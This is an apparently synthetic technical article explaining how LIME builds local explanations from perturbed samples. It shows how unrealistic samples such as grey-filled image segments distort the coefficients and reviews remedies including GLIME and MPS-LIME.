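# LIME explanations and unrealistic perturbed samples

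## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for an input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a technique for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It lists a few parts of the input, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

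Training a machine-learning model adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. A trained image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each label, say 0.8 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "husky". Looking at the internal numbers gives a person little idea why. LIME doesn't use them and treats the model as a black box. It feeds in altered copies of the photograph, records the outputs, and uses these to work out which parts of the picture mattered. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only inputs and outputs, and "local" because it describes the model's behaviour only around one input.

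Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to use a model at all. In their example of the first decision, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the disease.

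For the second decision, the researchers used a classifier that distinguishes messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. On newly collected web pages about religion, the classifier scored only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favored the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

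In the best-known LIME experiment, researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

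The husky experiment measured whether people noticed a flaw that the researchers had planted. It did not measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the black-box model does. An explanation can convince people because it agrees with common sense and still be wrong about the model. LIME's fidelity depends on the details of its procedure.

### From one input to a list of weights

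LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a photograph, these are segments, often called superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour. In a text they are words, and in a row of a table they are the columns. If the input has $d$ parts, a mask is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each part LIME keeps and a 0 for each part it removes. The mask of the original input is all ones.

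The algorithm draws a large number $N$ of random masks. From each mask $z'$ it builds a perturbed sample $z$, a copy of the input in which the parts marked zero are replaced with other content, called the fill. It then runs the black-box model $f$ on $z$ and records $f(z)$, the probability of the label that the user wants explained. A photograph with 100 segments and 1,000 masks yields a grid of 1,000 rows, each containing 100 ones and zeros and one probability. The remaining calculations use only this grid.

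Some rows should count for more than others. A copy with two parts missing is better evidence about the model's behaviour near the original than a copy with ninety missing. LIME therefore gives each perturbed sample a weight from a proximity kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $D(x,z)$ is a distance between it and the perturbed sample $z$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which the user or the software sets. A sample identical to the original has weight 1. The weight shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows, more slowly when $\sigma$ is large.

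The surrogate $g$ is the simple model that LIME fits to these outputs. It takes a mask as its input, and in most uses it is linear:

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + w_2 z'_2 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

Each $z'_j$ is the one or zero for part $j$, each $w_j$ is the coefficient of that part, and $w_0$ is a constant. To judge a candidate surrogate, LIME adds up its errors over all perturbed samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr)\,\Bigl[f\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr) - g\bigl({z'}^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

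The index $i$ runs over the $N$ perturbed samples, where $z^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th sample and ${z'}^{(i)}$ is its mask. For each sample, the formula squares the difference between the black-box output and the surrogate's output, then multiplies it by the kernel weight, so an error close to the original counts more than an equal error far away. The sum is called the weighted squared loss.

A list of a hundred coefficients would be of little use to a doctor, so the full objective also has a penalty for complexity:

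$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that minimizes the loss plus the penalty $\Omega(g)$. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for a linear surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for any other, so an explanation can use at most $K$ parts. A surrogate with few non-zero coefficients is called "sparse". Searching every set of $K$ parts would take too long, so they instead selected $K$ parts with Lasso, a method that drives small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted the coefficients of those parts with ordinary least squares.

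The usual LIME software for images departs from this procedure. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) formally describes the default version, which fits its coefficients by ridge regression, meaning least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients. The software keeps a coefficient for every segment and highlights the segments, usually five, with the largest positive coefficients.

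LIME's output is simple to read in principle. Ribeiro's introduction to the software gives an example from the same two newsgroups, using a model built from 500 decision trees. The model gave one message a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and LIME assigned coefficients of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both words from the header. The surrogate predicted that deleting both words would lower the probability to 0.31, and when Ribeiro deleted them, the model's new probability was close to that.

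The coefficients do not always predict the effect of a deletion so well, because each is a kind of average. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients approach when the number of samples is large. With a very wide kernel, and with each segment present in half of the samples, the result reduces to a plain difference:

$$w_j \approx \text{(mean output with segment } j \text{ shown)} - \text{(mean output with segment } j \text{ hidden)}$$

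Both means are taken over random arrangements of all the other segments. Suppose that a model outputs 1 when four particular segments are all visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding any one of the four in the intact picture changes the output from 1 to 0, yet each has a coefficient of only about 1/8, because the other three are all visible in just one arrangement out of eight. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples per run, that when the shape the model detects is spread over $p$ segments, each has a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. So a coefficient in an image explanation describes the model's behaviour across many heavily altered pictures, and odd outputs on those pictures distort the coefficient.

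Because the masks are random, a second run on the same input gives somewhat different coefficients. An explanation is stable if it changes little from run to run. Using more samples improves stability, and Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients of the unpenalised fit converge to fixed values as $N$ grows. However, the number of samples their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of segments, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a photograph with a hundred segments.

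### Perturbed samples for images, text and tables

Removing a part means something different for each kind of data. In the 2016 version, LIME greyed out the missing segments of a photograph. The usual software now gives each missing segment its own mean colour unless the user picks one fixed colour for all of them. If $x_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ in segment $j$ and $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean value of that segment, the new pixel is

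$$z_u = z'_j\,x_u + (1 - z'_j)\,\bar{x}_j$$

The equation returns the original pixel when the mask has a 1 and the mean when it has a 0. The choice of fill affects the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a segment important to the model can end up with a coefficient near zero if the fill looks much like the original content. A patch of even white snow would be one example, since its mean colour is still white.

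LIME perturbs a text by deleting words. By default, it treats the text as a "bag of words", a record of which words occur regardless of order, so a 0 in the mask removes every occurrence of a word. If a model depends on word order, the user can set LIME to treat each position separately, and it then replaces the word at that position with a meaningless placeholder.

Most models for tabular data require a value in every column, so LIME redraws values instead of removing them. By default, the software cuts each numerical column at its quartiles, which gives four bins with about a quarter of the training rows in each. For every perturbed sample, it draws a bin for each column, following the frequencies in the training data. It writes a 1 in the mask if the drawn bin contains the original value, which happens about one time in four for a numerical column. As Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues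 (2019) describe in *bLIMEy*, the software then turns each bin back into a number for the model by drawing from a normal distribution fitted to the bin and cut off at the bin's edges. Even a "kept" number therefore changes a little, and Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a hidden source of randomness in the explanations.

The software draws each column independently, which is a weakness when columns depend on one another. If the user turns the bins off, it draws numerical values from a normal distribution. According to the LIME package documentation, this distribution is centred on the mean of the training data by default. The user can choose to centre it on the row being explained instead.

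The main defaults of the official Python package are these:

| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | segment | distinct word | column |
| Effect of a 0 in the mask | mean colour of the segment | word deleted throughout | value from a different bin or category |
| Distance to the original | cosine, between masks | cosine, between masks, times 100 | straight-line, between masks |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75 × square root of the number of columns |
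| Samples per explanation | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The software's kernel differs slightly from the published formula. Its denominator is twice the squared width, where the 2016 paper has $\sigma^2$. All three versions measure distance between masks. For images, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out, this means that the weight of a perturbed sample depends only on how many segments are missing, not on which ones or on how the resulting picture looks. The weight is 0.98 with a tenth of the segments missing, 0.50 with half missing, and 0.02 with nine tenths missing. For tables in the default setting, the kernel hardly distinguishes between samples, since a row in which every column has changed still has a weight of 0.41.

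### Two meanings of "uniform"

Ribeiro and colleagues write that LIME draws the parts to keep "uniformly at random", with the number of draws "also uniformly sampled". The algorithm first picks how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many parts, with every part equally likely.

The usual image software instead keeps or removes each segment independently, with equal probability. Garreau and Mardaoui state this rule, and the official code implements it. The code fills a grid with zeros and ones, each with probability one half, then sets the first row to all ones so that the samples include the untouched photograph. Every possible mask is then equally likely, so the distribution is uniform over masks rather than over the number of parts. The official text explainer still uses two stages. It draws the number of words to delete, from one to all of them, and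 then draws the words. In the R version, the probability of removing a segment is a setting, according to the manual, *Package 'lime'*.

The two rules produce very different samples. For a photograph with 100 segments, about a tenth of the samples under the two-stage rule keep 90 segments or more, so the surrogate is fitted to a fair number of copies that a person would take for the original with a few blemishes. Under the coin-flip rule, about 96% of the samples keep between 40 and 60 segments, and the chance that any one sample keeps 90 or more is below one in a million billion. The kernel can do little about this, because it can only reweight existing samples, and its value ranges from 0.34 to 0.67 for those that keep between 40 and 60 segments. Apart from the untouched photograph in the first row, a default image explanation with this many segments is based on pictures missing about half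 their content. The problem is milder with ten segments, where roughly one sample in a hundred keeps nine or all ten.

### Inputs outside the data distribution

The inputs a model receives in training and in use follow a pattern called the data distribution. For a wildlife classifier, it consists of photographs of animals in woods, zoos and snowfields; for a model that rates film reviews, sentences people wrote about films; and for a hospital model, patient records in which age, weight and medical history fit together as they do in real people.

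An off-manifold sample, or out-of-distribution sample, is an input that the data distribution would produce rarely or never. Examples include a photograph of a husky with half of its body replaced by flat patches of colour, the text "The was and the never" left after removing words from a sentence about a film, and a patient record for a four-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. Almost all possible grids of pixels are noise, and realistic photographs occupy something like a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all grids. A perturbed sample can land far from that surface.

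Training gives little control over a model's outputs on inputs unlike its training examples, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers only to reduce errors on those examples. Two classifiers can agree on practically every real photograph and still disagree about a photograph with grey holes, and their test scores would not show the difference. One might treat the holes as missing information and lower its confidence. Another might respond to the grey, or to the sharp edges around the holes, as though these were features of an animal. Although these outputs reflect each model's real behavior, they reveal little about how it classified the intact photograph. LIME computes its coefficients from these outputs, so any peculiarities in them affect the explanation.

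Some perturbed samples stay on the data manifold. Deleting "very" from a review leaves a normal review, and replacing a patch of clear sky with its mean colour barely changes the picture. Training also matters, because a model that was trained on many pictures with blank patches has had its outputs on such pictures corrected.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on models they could inspect, logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models relied on, for both book and DVD reviews. However, the models' input only records which words are present, so deleting words from a review just makes it a shorter review, and the broken grammar has no effect. A neural network that takes whole sentences or pixels as input can be affected by such unrealistic samples, and the test doesn't show how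 faithful LIME's explanations are for those networks.

The LIME software reports how well the surrogate reproduces the black-box outputs, but it computes this score on the perturbed samples, so a surrogate can score highly by matching the model's behaviour on unrealistic images. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that the generated data were "too easy and uniform", and calls the generation of fake data "the main issue" with the method.

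### Known problems and the 2025 survey

LIME remains among the most widely used explanation methods. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, put the number of papers citing the original at 21,343 as of January 2025, and they review the many variants that researchers have proposed since. They sort the known problems into five classes:

- **Locality:** the perturbed samples may not represent the model's behaviour near the input in question.
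- **Fidelity:** the surrogate may fail to capture what the black-box model does.
- **Interpretability:** people may find the explanation hard to understand, or the form of it may not suit the kind of data.
- **Stability:** the explanation may change with small changes to the input, the sampling or the model, or simply from one run to the next.
- **Efficiency:** an explanation can take long to compute, since every perturbed sample requires a run of the black-box model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for one from an image network.

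In this scheme, unrealistic samples come partly under locality and partly under fidelity, where Knab and colleagues list a failure "to generate meaningful perturbed data points" among the causes. They also warn that the classes interact, so improving one can worsen another. Drawing more samples, for instance, takes longer and makes the coefficients more stable, but it does not make the samples more realistic. If the model's outputs on pictures with holes are misleading, the explanation will still be misleading however many of these pictures are used.

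## A three-segment example: how unrealistic samples change the weights

This invented example shows how a model's outputs on unrealistic pictures affect LIME's coefficients. A photograph has three segments: a bird, a branch and the sky. Suppose first that someone removes segments by painting in plausible background. The classifier then gives "bird" a score of 0.9 with the bird present and 0.1 without it, regardless of the branch and the sky. A faithful surrogate would have coefficients of 0.8 for the bird and 0 for the other two segments.

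LIME uses a grey fill instead. Suppose that the classifier copes with one grey segment, but that with two or more it labels the picture a jigsaw puzzle, as some real classifiers do, and scores "bird" 0. The eight possible masks then give these outputs:

| Bird | Branch | Sky | Output, realistic removal | Output, grey fill | Difference | Surrogate fitted to grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
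| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.425 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.225 |

If all eight masks count equally, each coefficient is exactly the shown-minus-hidden difference that LIME approaches with a very wide kernel:

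$$w_{\text{bird}} = \frac{0.9+0.9+0.9+0}{4} - \frac{0.1+0+0+0}{4} = 0.65$$

$$w_{\text{branch}} = \frac{0.9+0.9+0.1+0}{4} - \frac{0.9+0+0+0}{4} = 0.25$$

The sky's coefficient is also 0.25, by the same arithmetic, and the constant is −0.225. LIME therefore gives the branch and the sky positive weights, even though neither raises the model's output on realistic pictures.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, with equal weights, the coefficient of a part is its Banzhaf value. This quantity from game theory is the average change in output from adding that part, taken over every combination of the other parts. Adding the branch to a picture that already shows the bird and the sky changes nothing. Adding it to the bird alone raises the output from 0 to 0.9, because the picture now has one hole instead of two. Adding it to the sky alone raises the output from 0 to 0.1, and adding it to an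 all-grey picture changes nothing. The branch's coefficient is the average of these four changes, 1.0/4 or 0.25, and all of it comes from filling a hole in the picture.

R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Here the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean add up to 1.46 and the surrogate's squared errors add up to 0.365, so R-squared is 1 − 0.365/1.46 = 0.75, which gives little sign of the problem. The bird still ranks first, but the software's default display would highlight the branch and the sky too.

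### Splitting the coefficients in two

The same thing happens with any number of segments. Weighted least squares has a closed formula:

$$\hat{w} = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, y$$

$Z$ is the grid of masks with an extra column of ones for the constant, $W$ holds the kernel weights on its diagonal, and $y$ is the list of model outputs. Everything in front of $y$ depends only on the masks and the kernel. If each output is the sum of a realistic part $r$ (the model's output had the removal been realistic) and an artefact part $a$ (the difference that the fill makes), the coefficients are also a sum:

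$$\hat{w}(r + a) = \hat{w}(r) + \hat{w}(a)$$

For the bird picture, this gives

$$(0.65,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) = (0.80,\ 0,\ 0) + (-0.15,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$$

Garreau and Mardaoui prove the matching result for image LIME with many samples, which is that if a model is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. A ridge penalty of fixed strength also preserves this additivity. The Lasso step of the 2016 method does not, because it uses the model's outputs to choose which parts to keep. Artefacts can therefore also change which parts appear in the explanation.

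The split depends on which removals count as realistic. The area behind the bird might contain leaves, more sky or another bird, and each choice gives a somewhat different $r$. The artefact part therefore has no single true size for a real photograph, but an experimenter can compare fills and see how much the coefficients change.

The artefact part disappears if the model treats filled pictures as it would realistic ones, for instance because its training included many pictures with grey patches. It also disappears if the model's reaction to the fill is unrelated to which segments are showing. Under equal weights, this means the average reaction is the same whether a given segment is shown or hidden. In a photograph with dozens of segments, a classifier whose output fell by the same 0.2 on every picture with one or more holes would come very close to meeting this condition, and the constant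 would absorb the loss.

When the model's reaction to grey segments grows with their number, it doesn't cancel out of the coefficients. If every grey segment lowered the output by 0.05, every coefficient would rise by 0.05. The ranking would stay the same, but irrelevant segments would look useful. In the bird picture, the distortion is uneven: the bird's coefficient falls by 0.15, because its presence makes no difference once the other two segments are grey, while the coefficients of the branch and the sky rise by 0.25 each.

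Drawing more masks reduces only the random error around this sum. In the example, the standard error of the branch's coefficient is about 0.014 with 1,000 random masks and about 0.0014 with 100,000, but both estimates centre on 0.25 instead of 0. A user who reran LIME to check its stability would get nearly the same wrong coefficient each time.

### The limit for images

The difference of means is the wide-kernel case of a limit that Garreau and Mardaoui worked out for any kernel width. In simplified notation, their formula is

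$$\beta_j = A\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + B\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_j f] + C\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_k f]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random masks, $\pi$ is the kernel weight, and $f$ is the model's output on the altered picture. $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend only on the number of segments and the kernel width. The formula depends on the model only through its outputs on altered pictures, so anything odd about those outputs affects the limit. The formula omits the ridge penalty, which matters little at the default settings.

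For one kind of model, the limit is harmless. If the model just multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the coefficient of segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $x_u$ is the original pixel and $\bar{x}_u$ the fill. The kernel width drops out. Such a model cannot react to a combination of holes, so the branch gets no credit for what happens when the bird is grey. The coefficient still depends on the fill, but only on the fill within its own segment.

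Deep networks do react to combinations. Garreau and Mardaoui approximated LIME's coefficients by averaging a network's slope along a straight path from the photograph to its completely filled version. They compared the top five segments under the two methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Across 1,000 photographs, the index ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 for three large networks, against about 0.05 for a random choice. The approximation is much better than chance but misses much of what LIME reports for these networks.

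### Whether the kernel helps

The proximity kernel is meant to keep distant samples from mattering, and Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of it. With the default image kernel, the bird picture's samples have a weight of 1 with no holes, 0.76 with one, 0.24 with two and less than 0.001 with three. Refitting the surrogate with these weights gives 0.84 for the bird, 0.23 for the branch and 0.23 for the sky. The branch and the sky keep almost all of the credit they should not have received, even though the two-hole pictures count for only about a quarter as much as the original.

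With more segments, the coin-flip rule produces hardly any samples near the original photograph, where the kernel gives the most weight. Even with 50 segments, a sample keeps 40 or more of them about once in 84,000 draws, compared with about once in five under the two-stage rule. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, compare the coin-flip samples to a shell around the photograph with almost nothing inside it.

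How much a typical sample on that shell counts depends on the distance measure. For a photograph with 25 of its 50 segments missing, a kernel width of 0.25 and the software's version of the kernel, the weights are

$$\text{cosine:}\quad D = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{0.293^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right) \approx 0.50$$

$$\text{Euclidean:}\quad D = \sqrt{25} = 5, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{5^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right) \approx 10^{-87}$$

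A half-grey picture gets half the weight of the intact one under cosine distance and effectively none under Euclidean distance. The published formula, which omits the 2 in the denominator, gives weights of 0.25 for cosine distance and about $10^{-174}$ for Euclidean distance.

The 2016 paper specifies Euclidean distance (which it calls L2) for images, whereas the LIME package uses cosine distance. The package's default kernel therefore gives coin-flip samples nearly equal weights. Calculations in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) support this. With 10 to 25 features and the package's default widths, LIME turns outputs into coefficients in almost the same way as the equal-weight fit.

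With unlimited samples, a Euclidean kernel would nearly remove the bias in the bird example. The coefficients would be 0.80, 0.0003 and 0.0003, because pictures with two holes would get about 1/3,000 of the weight of pictures with one. With 1,000 samples, however, even the one-hole pictures have so little weight that the ridge penalty shrinks the bird's coefficient to about 0.03.

### GLIME's diagnosis and remedies

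Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability to these small weights. They calculate that with 20 segments a half-masked picture has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero. They also argue that, whatever the kernel, LIME's samples lie far from the photograph and always in the direction of the fill, so the surrogate cannot describe the model's behaviour near the photograph.

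Their experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. They explained each photograph with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 segments. For ResNet18 at a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Its R-squared was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

Most people run the software with different settings from the ones behind these figures. According to their appendix, Tan and colleagues explicitly set the distance to Euclidean, following the 2016 paper. They kept the width of 0.25, which the software pairs with cosine distance. The default kernel is closer to another of their settings, a width of 5, which gives a half-masked picture with 40 segments a weight of about 0.45. At that width, the small-weight problem largely goes away. The criticism of distant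 samples applies more strongly to the default software, because its kernel hardly discounts them.

GLIME is a family of methods that build the preference for nearby samples into the sampling. One member, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each segment independently with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every sample equal weight. Tan and colleagues prove that it has the same limit as LIME with a Euclidean kernel of the same width. At any given width, then, it reduces the random error and leaves the bias as it was.

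Choosing a smaller width can still reduce the bias. In the bird picture, when each segment stays with probability $q$, the branch and the sky each have a coefficient of $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only 0.09 at $q = 0.9$, which corresponds to a width of about 0.67 and gives the bird a coefficient of 0.81. Staying near the photograph therefore helps even with a grey fill. But small changes may reveal little. If a network can recognise a bird from its head or its wings alone, removing just one of them barely changes the output, so both look unimportant.

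Sampling too close to the original photograph produces explanations that are stable but uninformative. With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Binomial reached a Jaccard index of 0.998 at a width of 0.25, but 0.661 at a width of 5. By the published formula, the smaller width removes a given segment about once in nine million draws, so practically every sample is the untouched photograph. Near-perfect agreement between runs at this width is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation.

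Another member, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image and removes nothing, so it needs no fill. With 1,024 samples, its Jaccard index was about 0.91 at every width. However, it measures how the output responds to slight changes in pixel values rather than to the removal of parts of the image, and the noisy images can also be unlike the training data.

Tan and colleagues also ran LIME with six fills: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the segment's mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index between the explanations stayed below 0.7, including when only the top segment was compared. Some of that disagreement may be run-to-run noise, since LIME was unstable in their setup, but it fits the prediction that the fill changes the coefficients.

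In a small study with ten participants in each part, people rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding of correct predictions. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5, and LIME averaged 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. Like the husky experiment, these ratings do not measure fidelity.

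Rashid and colleagues' stratified sampling also targets random error. It draws samples with each number of kept segments equally often, then multiplies each sample's weight by a correction that restores the original proportions. With 50 segments, the correction is about 5.7 for a half-masked picture and 0.0005 for one that keeps 40 segments. The estimates can converge faster, but to the same values as with the original sampling.

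Rashid and colleagues had a practical reason for the change. They explained a photograph of a hyena, which a network had classified correctly with 99.46% probability, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and 1,000 samples per run. As the segments became finer, the range of outputs narrowed and the coefficients became smaller and more alike, until no clear region stood out in the explanation.

### Theory from 2026

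In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) give a general explanation of why fine segmentations are difficult. They treat LIME as a receiver decoding a message, the identity of the few segments that matter, from a series of noisy model outputs. Identifying 5 segments out of 50 takes about 21 bits of information, and 5 out of 200 takes about 31. Each output supplies a limited number of bits, and they prove that if the message requires more bits per query than that, the probability of error approaches one with any decoding method.

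Their theory treats the gap between the model and the linear surrogate as random noise, though they acknowledge that it is deterministic. This omits what matters most for the artefact problem, which is that the puzzle reaction in the bird example is the same every time and part of it rises and falls with the branch's presence. A decoder would count that part as part of the message, so it could recover the coefficients 0.65, 0.25 and 0.25 perfectly and still mislead the user about realistic pictures.

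*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, treats each choice of mask distribution and kernel as a separate method with its own coefficients. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, argues that because LIME changes inputs independently and ignores how they depend on one another, the surrogate may capture arbitrary behaviour on off-manifold samples.

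In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose a stricter kind of surrogate that uses at most $k$ features and exactly reproduces the model's output on the original input, which they call anchoring. They judge it by its relevance error, which measures how far the model's outputs differ from the original output on altered inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the original. They prove that this error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the surrogate's ordinary squared error, where a larger $\sigma$ now means samples closer to the original. For five features, the factor is 32 when all masks are equally likely and about 1.3 when $\sigma$ is 3, which is another argument for sampling near the original.

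In their experiments, LIME consistently failed the anchoring condition, and their own methods had lower relevance error across the settings they tried. But both error measures average over altered inputs, so a model's reaction to an unrealistic fill still counts as behaviour to explain. The surrogate for the bird picture also misses the anchor slightly, predicting 0.925 for the intact photograph instead of 0.9. Forcing it to predict 0.9 with the same constant changes the coefficients to 0.64, 0.24 and 0.24, so the branch and the sky keep nearly all their weight.

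## Sampling neighbouring image segments together: MPS-LIME

MPS-LIME (Modified Perturbed Sampling) changes which segments appear together, whereas GLIME changes how many are hidden at once. In *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020) object that LIME chooses whether to hide each segment independently, although neighbouring segments often belong to the same object. In a photograph of a dog, this can hide half of the head in scattered patches. Real photographs rarely look like that, because whatever hides a dog's ear usually hides the fur next to it too. The researchers argue that when most samples are unrealistic, they introduce false information and the surrogate fits poorly.

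### From segments to cliques

MPS-LIME first divides the photograph into segments, as LIME does, and builds a graph in which each segment is a node and touching segments are joined. It then lists every clique, which is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. A single segment counts as a clique, as do two touching segments and three that all touch one another. Each clique supplies one mask, and the remaining steps are the same as in the 2016 method. Shi and colleagues do not change how hidden segments are filled, whereas the later methods LIME-G and LILI fill them with generated content.

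Take a photograph with six segments laid like bricks. A, B and C form the top row, and D, E and F the bottom row. Besides its neighbours in the same row, A touches D and E, B touches E and F, and C touches F. The graph has these cliques:

| Segments in the clique | Samples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| 2 | AB, AD, AE, BC, BE, BF, CF, DE, EF | 9 |
| 3 | ABE, ADE, BCF, BEF | 4 |

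That makes 19 samples out of 64 possible masks. No sample pairs A with C, because they don't touch.

Shi and colleagues say the largest clique in their graphs has three segments. A clique of four is possible if three mutually touching segments enclose a fourth, but this makes little difference to the total. A flat map has fewer than seven cliques per segment, so a photograph with 66 segments yields at most 448 samples, compared with LIME's default of 1,000. The samples are also the same on every run if the segmentation stays fixed, which removes the random variation between LIME runs.

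### The test on six photographs

The researchers explained six predictions by Google's Inception network, a widely used image classifier. The surrogate columns show each surrogate's prediction for the intact photograph. This prediction should match the network's output.

| Photograph | Inception's output | LIME surrogate | MPS-LIME surrogate | R-squared, LIME | R-squared, MPS-LIME | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, MPS-LIME |
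|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.9935 | 1.6285 | 0.9783 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 232 | 91 |
| Yawl | 0.6077 | 0.8291 | 0.5973 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 230 | 114 |
| Butterfly | 0.9431 | 1.6668 | 0.9284 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 245 | 109 |
| Retriever | 0.5641 | 0.4822 | 0.5568 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 265 | 155 |
| Convertible | 0.9356 | 1.2854 | 0.9203 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 224 | 117 |
| Castle | 0.7646 | 1.0166 | 0.7531 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 227 | 153 |

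Four of LIME's six predictions are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear model's output isn't restricted to between 0 and 1. The samples also contribute to the problem. Nearly all of them have about half their segments missing, so the surrogate has to extrapolate to the intact photograph, where the sum of dozens of positive coefficients can easily exceed 1. This is a fault in the surrogate's predictions, but it doesn't prove that LIME ranked the segments wrongly, and most users look at the ranking.

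On average MPS-LIME took 52% as long as LIME, which is believable because fewer samples mean fewer runs of the network. The claim that its explanations are easier to understand rests on showing the top five segments for each photograph side by side, with no ratings from users. The conclusion mentions tests on a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, but the paper reports results only for Inception. Six photographs are also too few to show how often the method helps.

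### Why the R-squared values cannot be compared

The large gap in R-squared is the main evidence for better fidelity, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. R-squared compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the outputs, and each method's score uses only its own samples. Changing the samples changes both the errors and the spread, so R-squared can rise without any improvement in the explanation.

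In the bird example from the previous section, the surrogate fitted to all eight grey-filled masks had an R-squared of 0.75 and gave the bird a coefficient of 0.65, against 0.25 each for the branch and the sky. A second surrogate can be fitted to only five of those pictures: the intact photograph, the all-grey one, and the three that keep a single segment. The model outputs 0.9 for the intact photograph and 0 for the rest. The best linear fit to these outputs has a higher R-squared, 0.84, but it no longer singles out the bird, because all three segments get the same coefficient of about 0.34.

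Tan and colleagues found a similar dependence in their GLIME experiments: the fit of an explanation varied with the size of the region in which they measured it, and different sampling methods did best at different sizes. A fair test of MPS-LIME would score both surrogates on the same images, preferably realistic ones that neither was fitted to. Shi and colleagues report no such test, nor any measure of how realistic their samples are.

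### Are the cliques kept or removed?

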